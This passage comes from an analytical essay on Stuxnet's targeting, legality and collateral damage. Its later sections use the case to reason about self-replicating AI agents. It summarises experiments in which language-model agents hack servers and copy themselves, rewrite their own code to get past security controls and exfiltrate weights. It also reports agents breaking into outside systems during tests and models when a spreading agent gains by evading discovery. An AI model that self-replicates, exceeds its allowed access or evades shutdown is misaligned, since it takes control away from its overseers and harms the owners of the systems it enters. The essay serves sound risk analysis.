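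The attacker must know the target well enough to describe it uniquely. The valve version met this requirement with its labels and cascade layout. The rotor-speed version did not, because another plant with the same equipment and fast motors could have passed its check. Bellovin and colleagues say Stuxnet fully met the requirement, but they describe its check as including the units' layout, which is true only of the valve version.

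The weapon must also check its surroundings before it acts. Both versions did so before sabotaging anything, but the rotor-speed version put its attack code on a controller before testing the motors' speed, and it altered some larger controllers without checking whether they were at Natanz.

A weapon that spreads by itself must not seriously disrupt other computers as it spreads. Bellovin and colleagues say that Stuxnet would easily pass this test, whereas the Morris worm of 1988, which overloaded much of the early internet, would fail. Stuxnet was indeed mild by comparison. But they also write that the usual advice after any break-in is to wipe the disk and reinstall everything, whether or not the intruder damaged any files. By that standard, even a harmless infection makes work for the computer's owner, and Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers. The crashes in Iran that led to its discovery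 also count against it.

The attacker must then consider who depends on the target. Damage to a shared mail server, for example, could cut off a health ministry as well as the foreign ministry the attacker wanted to reach. Stuxnet posed little risk of this kind because its target, a closed enrichment plant, supplied no electricity or communications to anyone else. No deaths or injuries from the attack are known.

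Bellovin and colleagues treat reuse by others as a separate problem, and it is the one Stuxnet handled worst. They suggest hiding the important code, as Gauss did, and telling potential victims about the flaws once the weapon has served its purpose. Stuxnet's payload was readable, and there is no sign that the attackers warned Microsoft about any of the zero-days. They had a reason not to, since a fix would have closed their own way in during the operation. Disclosure therefore helps only if the attackers decide they have finished before someone else finds the weapon.

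In *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, Dave Aitel (2016), a security specialist and former NSA employee, objected that a draft of the paper used "cyber weapons" for both spying and attack tools. He argued that this confusion undermined its conclusions about preventing their spread. The published version distinguishes between payloads that steal data and payloads that do damage. But the two kinds of tool are difficult to separate cleanly. The spying tools Duqu and Flame shared code with a sabotage program, so a rule that covered only sabotage would have missed much of the code that others could reuse.

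Other proposed safeguards would have been hard to apply to Stuxnet. The ICRC article recommends geofencing, which restricts a program to certain internet addresses, and kill switches, which let its operators stop it. Local networks worldwide use the same private addresses, so an address alone could not have identified Natanz, and the operators had no direct way to send a stop command across the air gap. Bellovin and colleagues also discuss electronic markers for hospitals and other protected sites, similar to a red cross on a roof. They see several problems with these markers, including that an army could put one on its own computers and that a weapon might reveal itself by looking for one.

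### Was Stuxnet a use of force?

A program could meet all these technical conditions and still be illegal. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. No treaty explicitly governs cyber operations, and O'Meara (2025), in *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context*, thinks one is unlikely soon. The limits on using cyber operations in self-defence therefore depend mostly on how states and lawyers interpret the existing rules.

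The best-known interpretation of how international law applies to cyber operations is the Tallinn Manual of 2013, written by experts whom NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia invited. The manual does not bind any state. The experts agreed that an operation that damages objects or injures people is a use of force, and that Stuxnet was one. They disagreed on whether the damage to the centrifuges also made it an armed attack, a more serious category that would have given Iran the right to defend itself by force. An armed attack requires damage on a larger scale than a use of force does, so the uncertainty about how many centrifuges the worm broke matters more for that question.

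If Stuxnet was a use of force, the attackers' most plausible justification would be self-defence against a future Iranian bomb. O'Meara discusses the two requirements for such a claim, necessity and proportionality. Proportionality is easier to show than necessity, since the worm did far less harm than an air strike would have done. Many lawyers accept self-defence before an attack only if the attack is imminent, and a campaign designed to wear out centrifuges over years does not look like a response to an immediate threat. The US agencies' 2007 finding that Iran had halted its weapons programme further weakens the case for necessity. Neither suspected government has acknowledged the operation, so neither has had to offer a legal justification.

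The law of armed conflict bans indiscriminate weapons, but it is doubtful that this law applied to Stuxnet, because there was no openly acknowledged war between Iran and the suspected attackers. If it did apply, the spread to other countries would probably not have made the worm unlawful. The Tallinn Manual concludes that malware like Stuxnet, which spreads widely through civilian computers but damages only specific enemy equipment, does not break the rule against weapons with uncontrollable effects. Under this law, harm mainly means civilian deaths, injuries and damage to property, so the work of removing a worm counts for little.

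Whether Natanz was a military objective is harder to settle. An attacker may aim only at military objectives, however accurate the weapon. Iran has always described the plant as civilian, and international inspectors were monitoring it throughout the attack. The attackers presumably saw it as part of a weapons programme. The two sides disagreed about what the uranium was for, which no target check could have determined.

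## Stuxnet compared with worms that had no specific target

Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers, which is not many for a famous worm. Unusually, almost all the damage fell on one plant, while the payload did nothing on the other infected computers. A comparison with five indiscriminate worms only partly supports the idea that this was because Stuxnet had a specific goal. Three of the five did little lasting damage to the computers they infected, and the most destructive of the five also had a goal.

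### Five indiscriminate worms

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm in 1988. It infected the same computers repeatedly until they had no capacity left for other work. Slammer, which spread in 2003, only copied itself to random addresses. It was 376 bytes long, compared with about 500,000 for Stuxnet, and it sent so many copies that it clogged networks.

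Conficker, which appeared in 2008, infected computers so that criminals could control them remotely. WannaCry encrypted its victims' files in May 2017 and demanded a ransom. NotPetya followed a month later and looked similar, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) attributes WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia.

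The figures in this table are estimates, and the people who made them used different methods:

| Worm | Machines infected | Time to peak | Intended effect | Actual damage | What ended the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | About 6,000 | Less than a day | None, according to Morris | Computers slowed or stopped for days; no lost files | Administrators shared fixes |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | About 10 minutes | None beyond spreading | Cash machines and an emergency call centre failed | Network operators blocked its traffic; restarting a computer removed it |
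| Conficker, 2008 | Several million | Months | A network of computers for criminal use | Disrupted offices and much clean-up; little criminal use | It never ended completely; fixes and blocked addresses shrank it |
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 version | About 100,000 | Probably about a year | Broken centrifuges at Natanz | Up to about 1,000 centrifuges; clean-up elsewhere | Fixes, antivirus updates and finally the stop date |
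| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 | Less than a day | Ransom payments | Locked files; British hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments | A researcher registered a web address that made the worm stop |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Unknown, at least tens of thousands | Hours | Ruined computers in Ukraine | Ruined computers in dozens of countries | It ran out of connected networks and disabled the computers it infected |

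The attackers behind NotPetya targeted Ukraine by hiding the worm in an update to an accounting program that many companies there used for their taxes. But the payload did not check which country it was in, and the worm spread through company networks from Ukrainian offices to their parent firms, where it ruined more computers. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Even Rosneft, an oil company that the Russian state controls, reported an attack.

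The worms also spread at very different speeds. Slammer's infections at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, it would take about 16 doublings, or little more than two minutes, to get from one computer to 75,000, which is too fast for anyone to organise a response. Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers 66 weeks after one of its first infections. If it started from ten computers, its infections doubled every five weeks on average. Defenders had plenty of time to stop it, but for most of that time they did not know it existed.

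### Why money is a poor measure

Worms are usually ranked by cost. The White House estimated that NotPetya cost more than $10 billion. The US General Accounting Office estimated the cost of the Morris worm at between $100,000 and $10 million, a hundredfold range. Such totals can combine lost sales and staff time with the price of new equipment that the owners needed anyway. They also give more weight to rich victims, because a shipping line can lose more money in a day than a hospital that cancels operations.

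Stuxnet's cost to Iran depends on what counts as a loss. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, the security scholar Rebecca Slayton (2017) estimated that Iran spent only tens of millions of dollars on its side of the affair, but that both sides valued the nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. In a separate policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) put the delay to the programme at less than three months. At $10 billion a year, that delay cost Iran up to $2.5 billion, though the attackers would have counted it as a benefit.

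### Three other measures

**The share of infections that served the aim.** An infection helped Stuxnet's operators if it reached a computer that programmed the centrifuges' controllers, or if it was a step on the way there. Iran took centrifuges out of eleven cascades in the worst-hit module. Even if the worm needed a separate computer for each of them, only

11 / 100,000 = 0.011 percent

of the infected computers took part in the attack. Nobody knows how many more were on the route. If there were 500, the share rises to about half a percent, and more than 99 percent were still collateral infections.

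NotPetya was much less wasteful by this measure. The security company ESET estimated that 80 percent of the infections were in Ukraine, and all of those served the aim if it was to hurt that country. The true share may have been lower, because ESET's estimate came from its own detections and Maersk alone had tens of thousands of computers to rebuild. WannaCry's operators had received only about 330 payments by mid-June 2017, less than 0.2 percent of the number of infected machines. A low share means that a worm spread further than its aim required, but not necessarily that it was harmful.

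**Harm per infected machine.** If Stuxnet broke all 1,000 centrifuges, the average is

1,000 / 100,000 = 0.01

centrifuges per infected computer, or one for every hundred. If it broke only the 565 to 852 that ordinary failures would not explain, the average is between 0.006 and 0.009. NotPetya's figure is close to one, since it disabled most of the computers on which it ran, while for Slammer it is about zero. A centrifuge is not an office computer, so only the large differences mean anything. Stuxnet's average also hides how concentrated the harm was, since almost all the infected computers led to no broken machinery at all.

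**Harm to bystanders.** Nobody has reported damaged machinery outside Iran, but people had to find the worm and remove it. If that took an average of one hour per computer, the total was 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The one-hour average is an assumption, and industrial computers would have taken much longer. This harm was real but small compared with NotPetya's. Even a worm with no payload can harm bystanders, as Slammer did when its traffic disrupted an emergency call centre.

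Stuxnet does badly on the share of useful infections and well on both measures of harm. Money totals would hide this difference.

### What the specific aim cost

Symantec guessed that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers six months, or two and a half to five person-years of work. At $300,000 per person-year, that is at most $1.5 million. The guess leaves out testers and managers, and Symantec made it before analyzing the valve version, whose developers were already at work in 2005. Symantec also thought someone might have had to break into two companies to steal the certificates that made the worm's drivers look legitimate.

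Slayton estimated that the whole operation cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars. At $200 million, each of the 1,000 centrifuges would have cost them $200,000. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and Slayton did the analysis largely to show how uncertain they are. But even if the true total was a tenth as large, writing the program was a small part of it.

According to Slayton, the largest expense was intelligence. Engineers pass on much of what they know about running a plant by word of mouth, so an attacker cannot find it on a computer and has to send people to get it, which is slow and dangerous. The valve attack supports this, because its developers knew how often certain valves at Natanz opened on a normal day.

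Langner found that Iranian television had shown the plant's control-room screens, including the layout of the cascades and pressure readings, although he had assumed that the plant's design was inaccessible. The footage he describes dates from 2008 or later, after the valve version was finished, so the attackers must have had other sources.

They also needed somewhere to test the program. Langner inferred that they had a working cascade running on real uranium gas. His inference is stronger for the valve attack, which depended on how gas builds up across many connected stages, than for the speed changes, which a few centrifuges might have been enough to test. The New York Times reported in January 2011 that Israel had tested the worm on similar centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear site. This fits Langner's conclusion, though the newspaper's sources were mostly anonymous.

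All this work could become useless if Iran changed the plant. The valve version was more vulnerable because its check was strict, though some of what it tested was unlikely to change quickly. Langner notes that welded pipes fixed the arrangement of a cascade, so Iran could not alter it without major work, and Iran kept the 164-centrifuge layout until 2012. But the valve version also checked labels, which are only text in a project file, and an engineer could have changed them in an afternoon. The rotor-speed version's looser check avoided that risk.

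In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued from the Stuxnet case that turning software into a weapon is so complex that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally think. He also argued that such weapons slightly increase the power of states that are already strong. Many officials believed instead that the internet gave weak attackers an advantage over strong states.

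This argument applies less to WannaCry and NotPetya, which both spread with the help of a tool leaked from the NSA and needed neither a test plant nor knowledge of a particular machine. Attackers who don't care what they hit can avoid most of what Stuxnet's developers had to spend. Slayton similarly distinguishes breaking into computers, which can be cheap, from causing a chosen physical effect, which is not.

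Langner, on the other hand, calls digital weapons "dirt cheap". He and Slayton can both be right, because Langner is comparing them with conventional military force, and a few hundred million dollars is far less than a war costs, even if it is a lot for a computer program. Slayton also warns against taking comfort in the expense, since both sides valued Iran's programme far more than they spent on the attack or the defence, and another determined attacker might pay as much.

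### Did the specific goal keep the damage small?

An attacker's choice of target protects other computers only if the worm checks for that target before doing harm. The attackers behind NotPetya apparently wanted to hurt Ukraine, but nothing in its payload stopped it from doing harm elsewhere. Worms without a specific target can also do little damage. The Morris worm and Slammer, for example, left files intact because they had no destructive payload.

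Stuxnet's own two versions are a better comparison, because they targeted the same plant and probably came from the same states. Both versions had the same goal, but the second could spread far more freely than the first, so the goal cannot have determined how far the worm spread.

Stuxnet's specific goal helps explain why the payload stayed idle elsewhere, but only because so few plants resembled Natanz. Suppose the worm infects *n* engineering computers outside its target, and a fraction *m* of them control equipment that passes the check. It will then attack about *n* × *m* plants by mistake. With 1,000 such computers and one match in 100,000, the expected number of mistaken attacks is 0.01. If the attackers had wanted to stop a common type of pump, and one computer in ten controlled such a pump, the worm would still have had a specific goal, but the expected number would be 100.

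There are several rival explanations for the limited damage.

State authorship alone explains little of Stuxnet's restraint, since WannaCry and NotPetya had state authors too. Governments have lawyers and chains of command, which could make them careful, but the states behind Stuxnet would have to have been more careful than the others. Langner doubts that other attackers would worry about collateral damage as much as American cyber forces do. If the states behind Stuxnet were more careful, they applied that care through the target check, so it is not really an alternative explanation to the specific goal. It may be why the developers turned the goal into a strict test.

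Fear of detection would have given the attackers a reason to keep the payload idle outside its target even if they cared nothing for bystanders. It also explains why they limited the damage inside Natanz itself, which concern for bystanders does not. After the worm was discovered in 2010, there was little secrecy left to protect, and attackers worried about bystanders could have told owners, even anonymously, how to clean their computers and controllers. There is no sign that they did. This counts slightly in favour of secrecy as the motive, though such a message might have helped investigators identify them, and Iran would have read it too.

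Even a perfect attack could not have destroyed more than the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. This limited the damage there, but it does not explain why other plants were not damaged.

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer argued that when attackers work secretly through an enemy's own systems, gaining speed, intensity of effect or control usually means losing some of the other two. Stuxnet's developers spent years gaining close control over a few machines, and the effect was modest. NotPetya spread in hours and did enormous damage, but its developers could not confine it. On this view, Stuxnet did little damage because it was a covert operation, and a different goal would have made little difference.

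The security scholar Jason Healey objects that states may not have been willing to take greater risks yet, according to Aanonsen's *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025). If Healey is right, the small effects seen so far are partly a choice. Stuxnet fits both Healey's view and Maschmeyer's. Its developers chose to do less damage than they could have, but apparently did so to keep the operation secret, which is the constraint Maschmeyer describes.

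The attackers also may not have needed to do much damage. Aanonsen, drawing mainly on the reporter David Sanger, recounts that President Bush saw two bad options. He could support an Israeli air strike on Natanz or continue with diplomacy that might fail and would not reassure Israel. He asked for a third option and was given the cyber operation. If its main purpose was to persuade Israel to wait, a few hundred broken centrifuges may have been enough. Lindsay (2025) returned to the case in a chapter of *Age of Deception* that reinterprets Stuxnet as secret diplomacy.

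The narrow target check and the rarity of plants like Natanz together best explain why the worm wrecked no machinery elsewhere. Secrecy and the difficulty of the attack better explain why the damage at Natanz was modest. None of these factors kept the worm from infecting computers that had nothing to do with the plant.

### How much one case can show

In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Valeriano (2017) criticised Slayton's use of Stuxnet to assess the costs of attack and defence. Valeriano called the worm "likely an outlier" and wanted researchers to build databases of many incidents instead. Slayton replied that people study the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl because they were important, not because they were typical. Slayton also doubted that a database could hold the necessary information, because many victims keep quiet and attackers rarely reveal failed attempts.

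Stuxnet shows that a self-copying program need not harm every kind of machine it infects, and that a specific goal does not necessarily keep a worm close to its target. One case is enough to disprove a general rule, but it cannot show how often a target check will work. Even if such checks failed half the time, this one would have had an even chance of succeeding.

The known cases are also a biased sample. A targeted worm that wrecked other people's machinery would soon attract attention, while one that never left its target might stay secret for decades, as fast16 nearly did. Targeting may therefore work more often than the public record suggests. Separating the effect of a narrow goal from that of secrecy would require a worm with an equally narrow target whose makers wanted it publicized, and none is known.

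## What Stuxnet implies for self-copying AI with a goal

AI programs can now break into a computer, install a working copy of themselves there and have that copy attack the next computer. So far researchers have shown this only on test networks with planted weaknesses. Stuxnet is the best-documented self-copying program with one definite purpose. People can cite it to argue either that a self-copying AI would do little harm beyond its goal or that nobody could confine such an AI.

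Such a program combines a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with software that lets the model run commands on a computer. Developers call the combination an agent. Most of the agent's size comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's knowledge. Large models need a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once.

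### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a prototype worm steered by a language model. The six researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, used an unaltered open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre GPU. They did not name the model, and they withheld most details of the supporting software.

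Their test network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual computers that included servers, workstations and smart devices. Each had at least one planted weakness. The worm started on one computer with no information about the others, and its goal was to take over as many as it could. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

| Stage | Computers reached, average of 33 | Success rate |
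|---|---|---|
| Found the weakness | 31.3 | 82% of attempts |
| Took full control | 23.1 | 44% of attempts |
| Started a working copy | 20.4 | 88% of the computers it controlled |

A single attempt by the worm often failed, usually because the model had chosen a workable attack but made mistakes in the code. Other copies then tried the same computer. By the end of an average run, 62 percent of the network held a copy, and the longest chains had seven generations.

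The worm could also exploit flaws its developers had not prepared it for. Three computers had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. When given the public warnings about these flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. By contrast, Stuxnet and WannaCry carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching a few flaws blocked most of the ways they could spread.

The test was easy in several ways. No computer had antivirus software or any other active defence, and each could reach all the others. The researchers had deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide. It spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. It adds that owners could still block such a worm by dividing up their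 networks, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing flaws.

In the main runs, all copies shared a pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied, so the worm did not have to set up its model on a captured machine. The researchers tested that step separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

### Replication tests

AI systems have quickly gained skills needed for self-replication. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on these skills separately. They found that the models already had many of the skills but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

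A year later, researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told each model to break into a server and install a working AI model there:

| Attacking model | Released | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
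| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | not given | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | not given | 16 of 48 | 33% |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times, so it succeeded in only 15 percent of all its runs. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead, because their own weights stay with the companies that made them.

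In another test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through three more servers in a chain that crossed three continents. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

An outbreak could grow even if most copying attempts failed. In the last stage of another chain, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 6 of 94 attempts. If every attempt took as long as a successful copy, 30 to 60 minutes, each copy would produce a new one every 8 to 16 hours on average. The outbreak would grow as long as copies survived longer than that and kept finding suitable servers. Air and colleagues think a shortage of suitable servers is probably the main obstacle, since each must be reachable, have a known kind of weakness and contain a powerful enough GPU.

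The test servers were simple. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told the same reporters that the world was fast approaching the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI.

The models in these tests copied themselves because researchers had told them to. Evidence about what agents do without such instructions comes mostly from security tests that went wrong. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one such test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, as quoted in Pixel Envy's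 *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure*. These cases show agents acting outside their test environments, but they are not examples of self-copying.

### Anthropic's warning about smart devices

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models could be months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as televisions and ovens. Most earlier discussion of self-copying AI had assumed that it would need data-centre hardware. They expected the number of infected devices to double every few days, which is slow for a worm, but saw no central point at which anyone could shut the AI off.

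Zhou and Freeman's evidence came from separate experiments. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together the boxes ran it slowly. Zhou and Freeman also found that a model with 9 billion weights could get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

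The researchers tested the spread itself on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed many of the steps but not the whole sequence. The researchers expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software started the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. His objection is fair about breaking in, but it does not affect the finding that cheap devices can run a capable model, which is the newer part of the warning.

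### The reassuring argument

Someone who wants to draw comfort from Stuxnet can argue in four steps:

1. Only capable states managed to build a self-copying program with a definite physical goal.
2. They needed rare knowledge of one plant and somewhere to test the attack.
3. The damage stayed within that plant.
4. The worm stopped spreading on a date its developers had chosen.

A self-copying AI with a similar goal would then also be rare, narrow in its effects and temporary.

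The main parts of this argument are older than AI worms. Thomas Rid argued in 2012 that the more powerful a cyber-weapon is, the fewer systems it can harm. Jon Lindsay argued from Stuxnet that such weapons are hard to build and mostly help states that are already strong, and Rebecca Slayton found that intelligence was the largest cost. None of these works was about AI. Bonifacic's 2026 feature, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, comes closer to this argument, and its summary calls the threat "less novel than it seems". O'Reilly and Kurtzer are also sceptical, but they object to the conditions of particular tests and do not appeal to earlier worms.

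The points about resources and knowledge are strong for physical goals. Writing Stuxnet's code was a small part of the cost of the operation, so an AI that writes code faster would save only that part. But they don't apply to goals such as gaining computing power or stealing passwords, which require no special knowledge of a plant and no centrifuges to practise on. The Toronto group, with six people and access to 30 GPUs, built a worm whose goal was to take over as many computers as possible.

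An AI worm would be as harmless as Stuxnet outside its target only if it also had a strict target check and a rare target. Stuxnet's stop date is the weakest support for the argument, because fixes and antivirus updates had already been working against the worm for almost two years by then.

### The opposing argument

The same history can support the opposite conclusion. Stuxnet's developers chose to limit its spread, and other developers could leave such limits out. Even with the limits, the worm infected about 100,000 computers, nearly all of which were useless to the operation. Its operators also could not recall the attack code once it was on a controller.

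An AI worm might not keep the limits its developers gave it. Guan and colleagues saw their agent change its own code several times after failed attempts, sometimes to get around security controls inside the test network. They concluded that no safeguard was reliable if it ran on a computer the agent controlled, and they put their containment outside its reach. Stuxnet's limits were all inside the worm, and they held because it could not rewrite itself. The stop date set in 2009 still applied in June 2012. A self-modifying agent could delete a stop date that interfered with its task. Nobody has reported an agent doing this, and the code changes that Guan and colleagues saw were responses to failure, not to an approaching deadline.

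The Toronto group's program also could not run until a separate service confirmed that it was inside the test network. Stuxnet had no such safeguard and kept spreading by default until a set date. Researchers and companies that run agents on their own computers can use this method, but an attacker could hardly use it behind an air gap, where a copy cannot reach such a service.

An AI worm could be harder to recall than Stuxnet. Stuxnet's operators lost contact with their copies when others blocked two servers. The Toronto worm runs its model on captured computers, so it needs neither its creators' servers nor an AI company's service. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, suggested that people may have to release their own AI agents to hunt such programs. That would put a second population of self-directed programs on other people's computers, and it is unclear who could recall them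 either.

Stuxnet's developers set no boundary on where it could spread, so it did not escape from one. Its history is good evidence that builders may tolerate many collateral infections, but it does little to show that a program will escape limits that forbid such infections.

### What an extra copy is worth

Stuxnet's operators needed the worm to reach a few computers at Natanz. Once it had, a copy in an Indonesian office was of almost no use to them. It might have passed on an update or reported a useful contact, but it also gave a security company one more chance to find the worm. For an agent whose goal benefits from more computing power, a copy in that office could be useful for the computing power alone.

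A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each infected computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the worm a route to its target, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to its discovery. With *n* infected computers, the chance that a targeted worm gets through and stays hidden is

(1 − 0.999ⁿ) × 0.9999ⁿ.

Now suppose instead that an agent wants as many computers as possible to work for it. If discovery ends the outbreak completely, it can expect to have

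*n* × 0.9999ⁿ

computers left. If defenders who discover it can remove only nine tenths of the copies, the expected number is

*n* × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ).

| Infected computers | Targeted worm succeeds and stays hidden | Working computers if discovery ends the outbreak | Working computers if a tenth survive discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 99 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 57% | 905 | 914 |
| 2,400 | 72% | 1,888 | 1,939 |
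| 10,000 | 37% | 3,679 | 4,311 |
| 100,000 | less than 0.01% | 5 | 10,004 |

The targeted worm does best with about 2,400 infections. An agent whose goal is computing power does best with 10,000 if discovery means losing every copy, so it also has a reason to limit its spread. That reason disappears if a tenth of the copies survive, because in a very large outbreak every ten additional infections then leave one more working computer, even if discovery is certain. The agent's reason to stop therefore depends mainly on whether defenders can remove nearly every copy. The probabilities behind these figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

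The Toronto design suggests that this would be difficult. Every captured computer adds either computing power or reach, according to cleverhans, the laboratory's website. In a blog post quoted by Gizmodo, the authors add that even a machine with no valuable data is worth capturing, because the worm can attack others from it. The paper says that if defenders disable some infected computers, the remaining copies can carry on and reinfect cleaned ones. But no defenders took part in the experiment, so it did not measure how many copies would survive a serious clean-up.

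Extra copies also helped less in the measurements than the design implies. Guan and colleagues observed roughly linear growth in infections, which slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets. If each new copy had found victims as fast as the first, growth would have been exponential at the start. The small network and the shared pool of GPUs may explain the difference. In the main runs, new copies added no computing power, so those runs did not measure what happens when they do.

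Copies also differ greatly in value. *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the Anthropic researchers calling data-centre GPUs a "clear, high-value target". By contrast, an agent would have to capture 15 TV boxes to run one slow copy of the model the researchers tested.

### Does every goal reward copying?

Air and colleagues restate an old argument that almost any ambitious goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, because an agent with a long task does better the longer it survives and the more resources it controls. On this view, because Stuxnet could not plan, it did not try to gain more than its few useful copies. An intelligent agent with the same target might want thousands of computers to search for a route into the plant, or keep spare copies in case Iran removed the first ones.

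Anthropic has reported an experiment in which a modest goal led to copying. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes how three instances of the same Claude model, working on one shared piece of software with conflicting objectives, ended up using self-replicating malware against one another. The rivalry seems to have made copying useful, since rewriting a program does not require a worm and the goal alone would not have led anyone to expect one.

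But copying was rare or absent in other settings. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although models' success rate when told to try rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents suggesting it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. The agent's situation seems to matter at least as much as the general usefulness of resources.

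The need for stealth can also favour making few copies, even for an agent that wants computing power. Stuxnet was about 500 kilobytes, while the larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, some 240,000 times as much. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes experts who said that moving so much data through a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Sudden activity on a captured GPU could also give the agent away. An agent that expected people to shut it down after discovery might reasonably prefer a few well-hidden copies to thousands of conspicuous ones.

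Air and colleagues reply that large transfers and busy GPUs are normal wherever people work with AI. They also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would be enough time for 240 one-hour attempts. These points weaken the argument from stealth for a server in an AI company. They weaken it much less for an engineer's laptop at an isolated plant, where 119 gigabytes of new data would fill much of the disk.

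### How far the worm can reach

AI changes a worm's reach more than any of its other properties, and the evidence for this change is the strongest. A worm that can work out new attacks does not stop spreading when a software company fixes four flaws. The Toronto runs demonstrated this ability on Linux, Windows and smart devices, and on flaws newer than the model.

The tests have not shown that AI helps a worm cross an air gap. Stuxnet's developers needed people to carry USB sticks and laptops across, and an AI worm would too. If the worm relied on a model running on a distant GPU, it would lose contact with that model as soon as it crossed. To keep going, it would need a model small enough to run on the isolated computers, and in October 2026 the small models that Anthropic tested could not yet complete the whole sequence. Qwen3.6-27B could, but Palisade ran it on a data-centre GPU.

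### How it recognises the target

Stuxnet compared the equipment it found with a fixed description, so new labels on the valves could have defeated the valve version. An AI could read the new labels, a maintenance manual and the engineers' emails, and conclude it was still in the right plant. It could also find a target that its makers could not describe in advance. Guan and colleagues expect that states could combine worms like theirs with target discrimination to gain lasting access to chosen systems.

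Nobody has published a test of whether an AI worm can tell the right plant from the wrong one. The nearest evidence is that the Toronto worm found the planted weakness in 82 percent of attempts. When it failed, it had often identified a nonexistent weakness or focused on a harmless program. Similar errors in a target check would be dangerous. If the worm reached 1,000 engineering computers at other plants and wrongly accepted 1 percent of them, it would attack ten plants by mistake. With a fixed check that only one plant in 100,000 passes, the average would be 0.01 mistaken attacks.

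Repeated attempts would make this worse. They helped the Toronto worm break into computers, since one success among many failures is enough. In a target check, one wrong answer is enough to cause damage. If 20 copies each judge the same innocent plant independently, with a 1 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them attacks is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

A careful developer could let the AI find possible targets but still require a fixed check before it does any damage. That would keep Stuxnet's precision, but the developer would again need detailed knowledge of the plant.

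An AI worm might also be easier to understand once caught. Analysts needed months to work out what Stuxnet was looking for. In Palisade's chain across three continents, each copy passed the original instructions to the next in plain language. Someone who recovered a similar worm might learn its goal by reading a paragraph of instructions, unless the developers had encrypted them.

### What it can do to machinery

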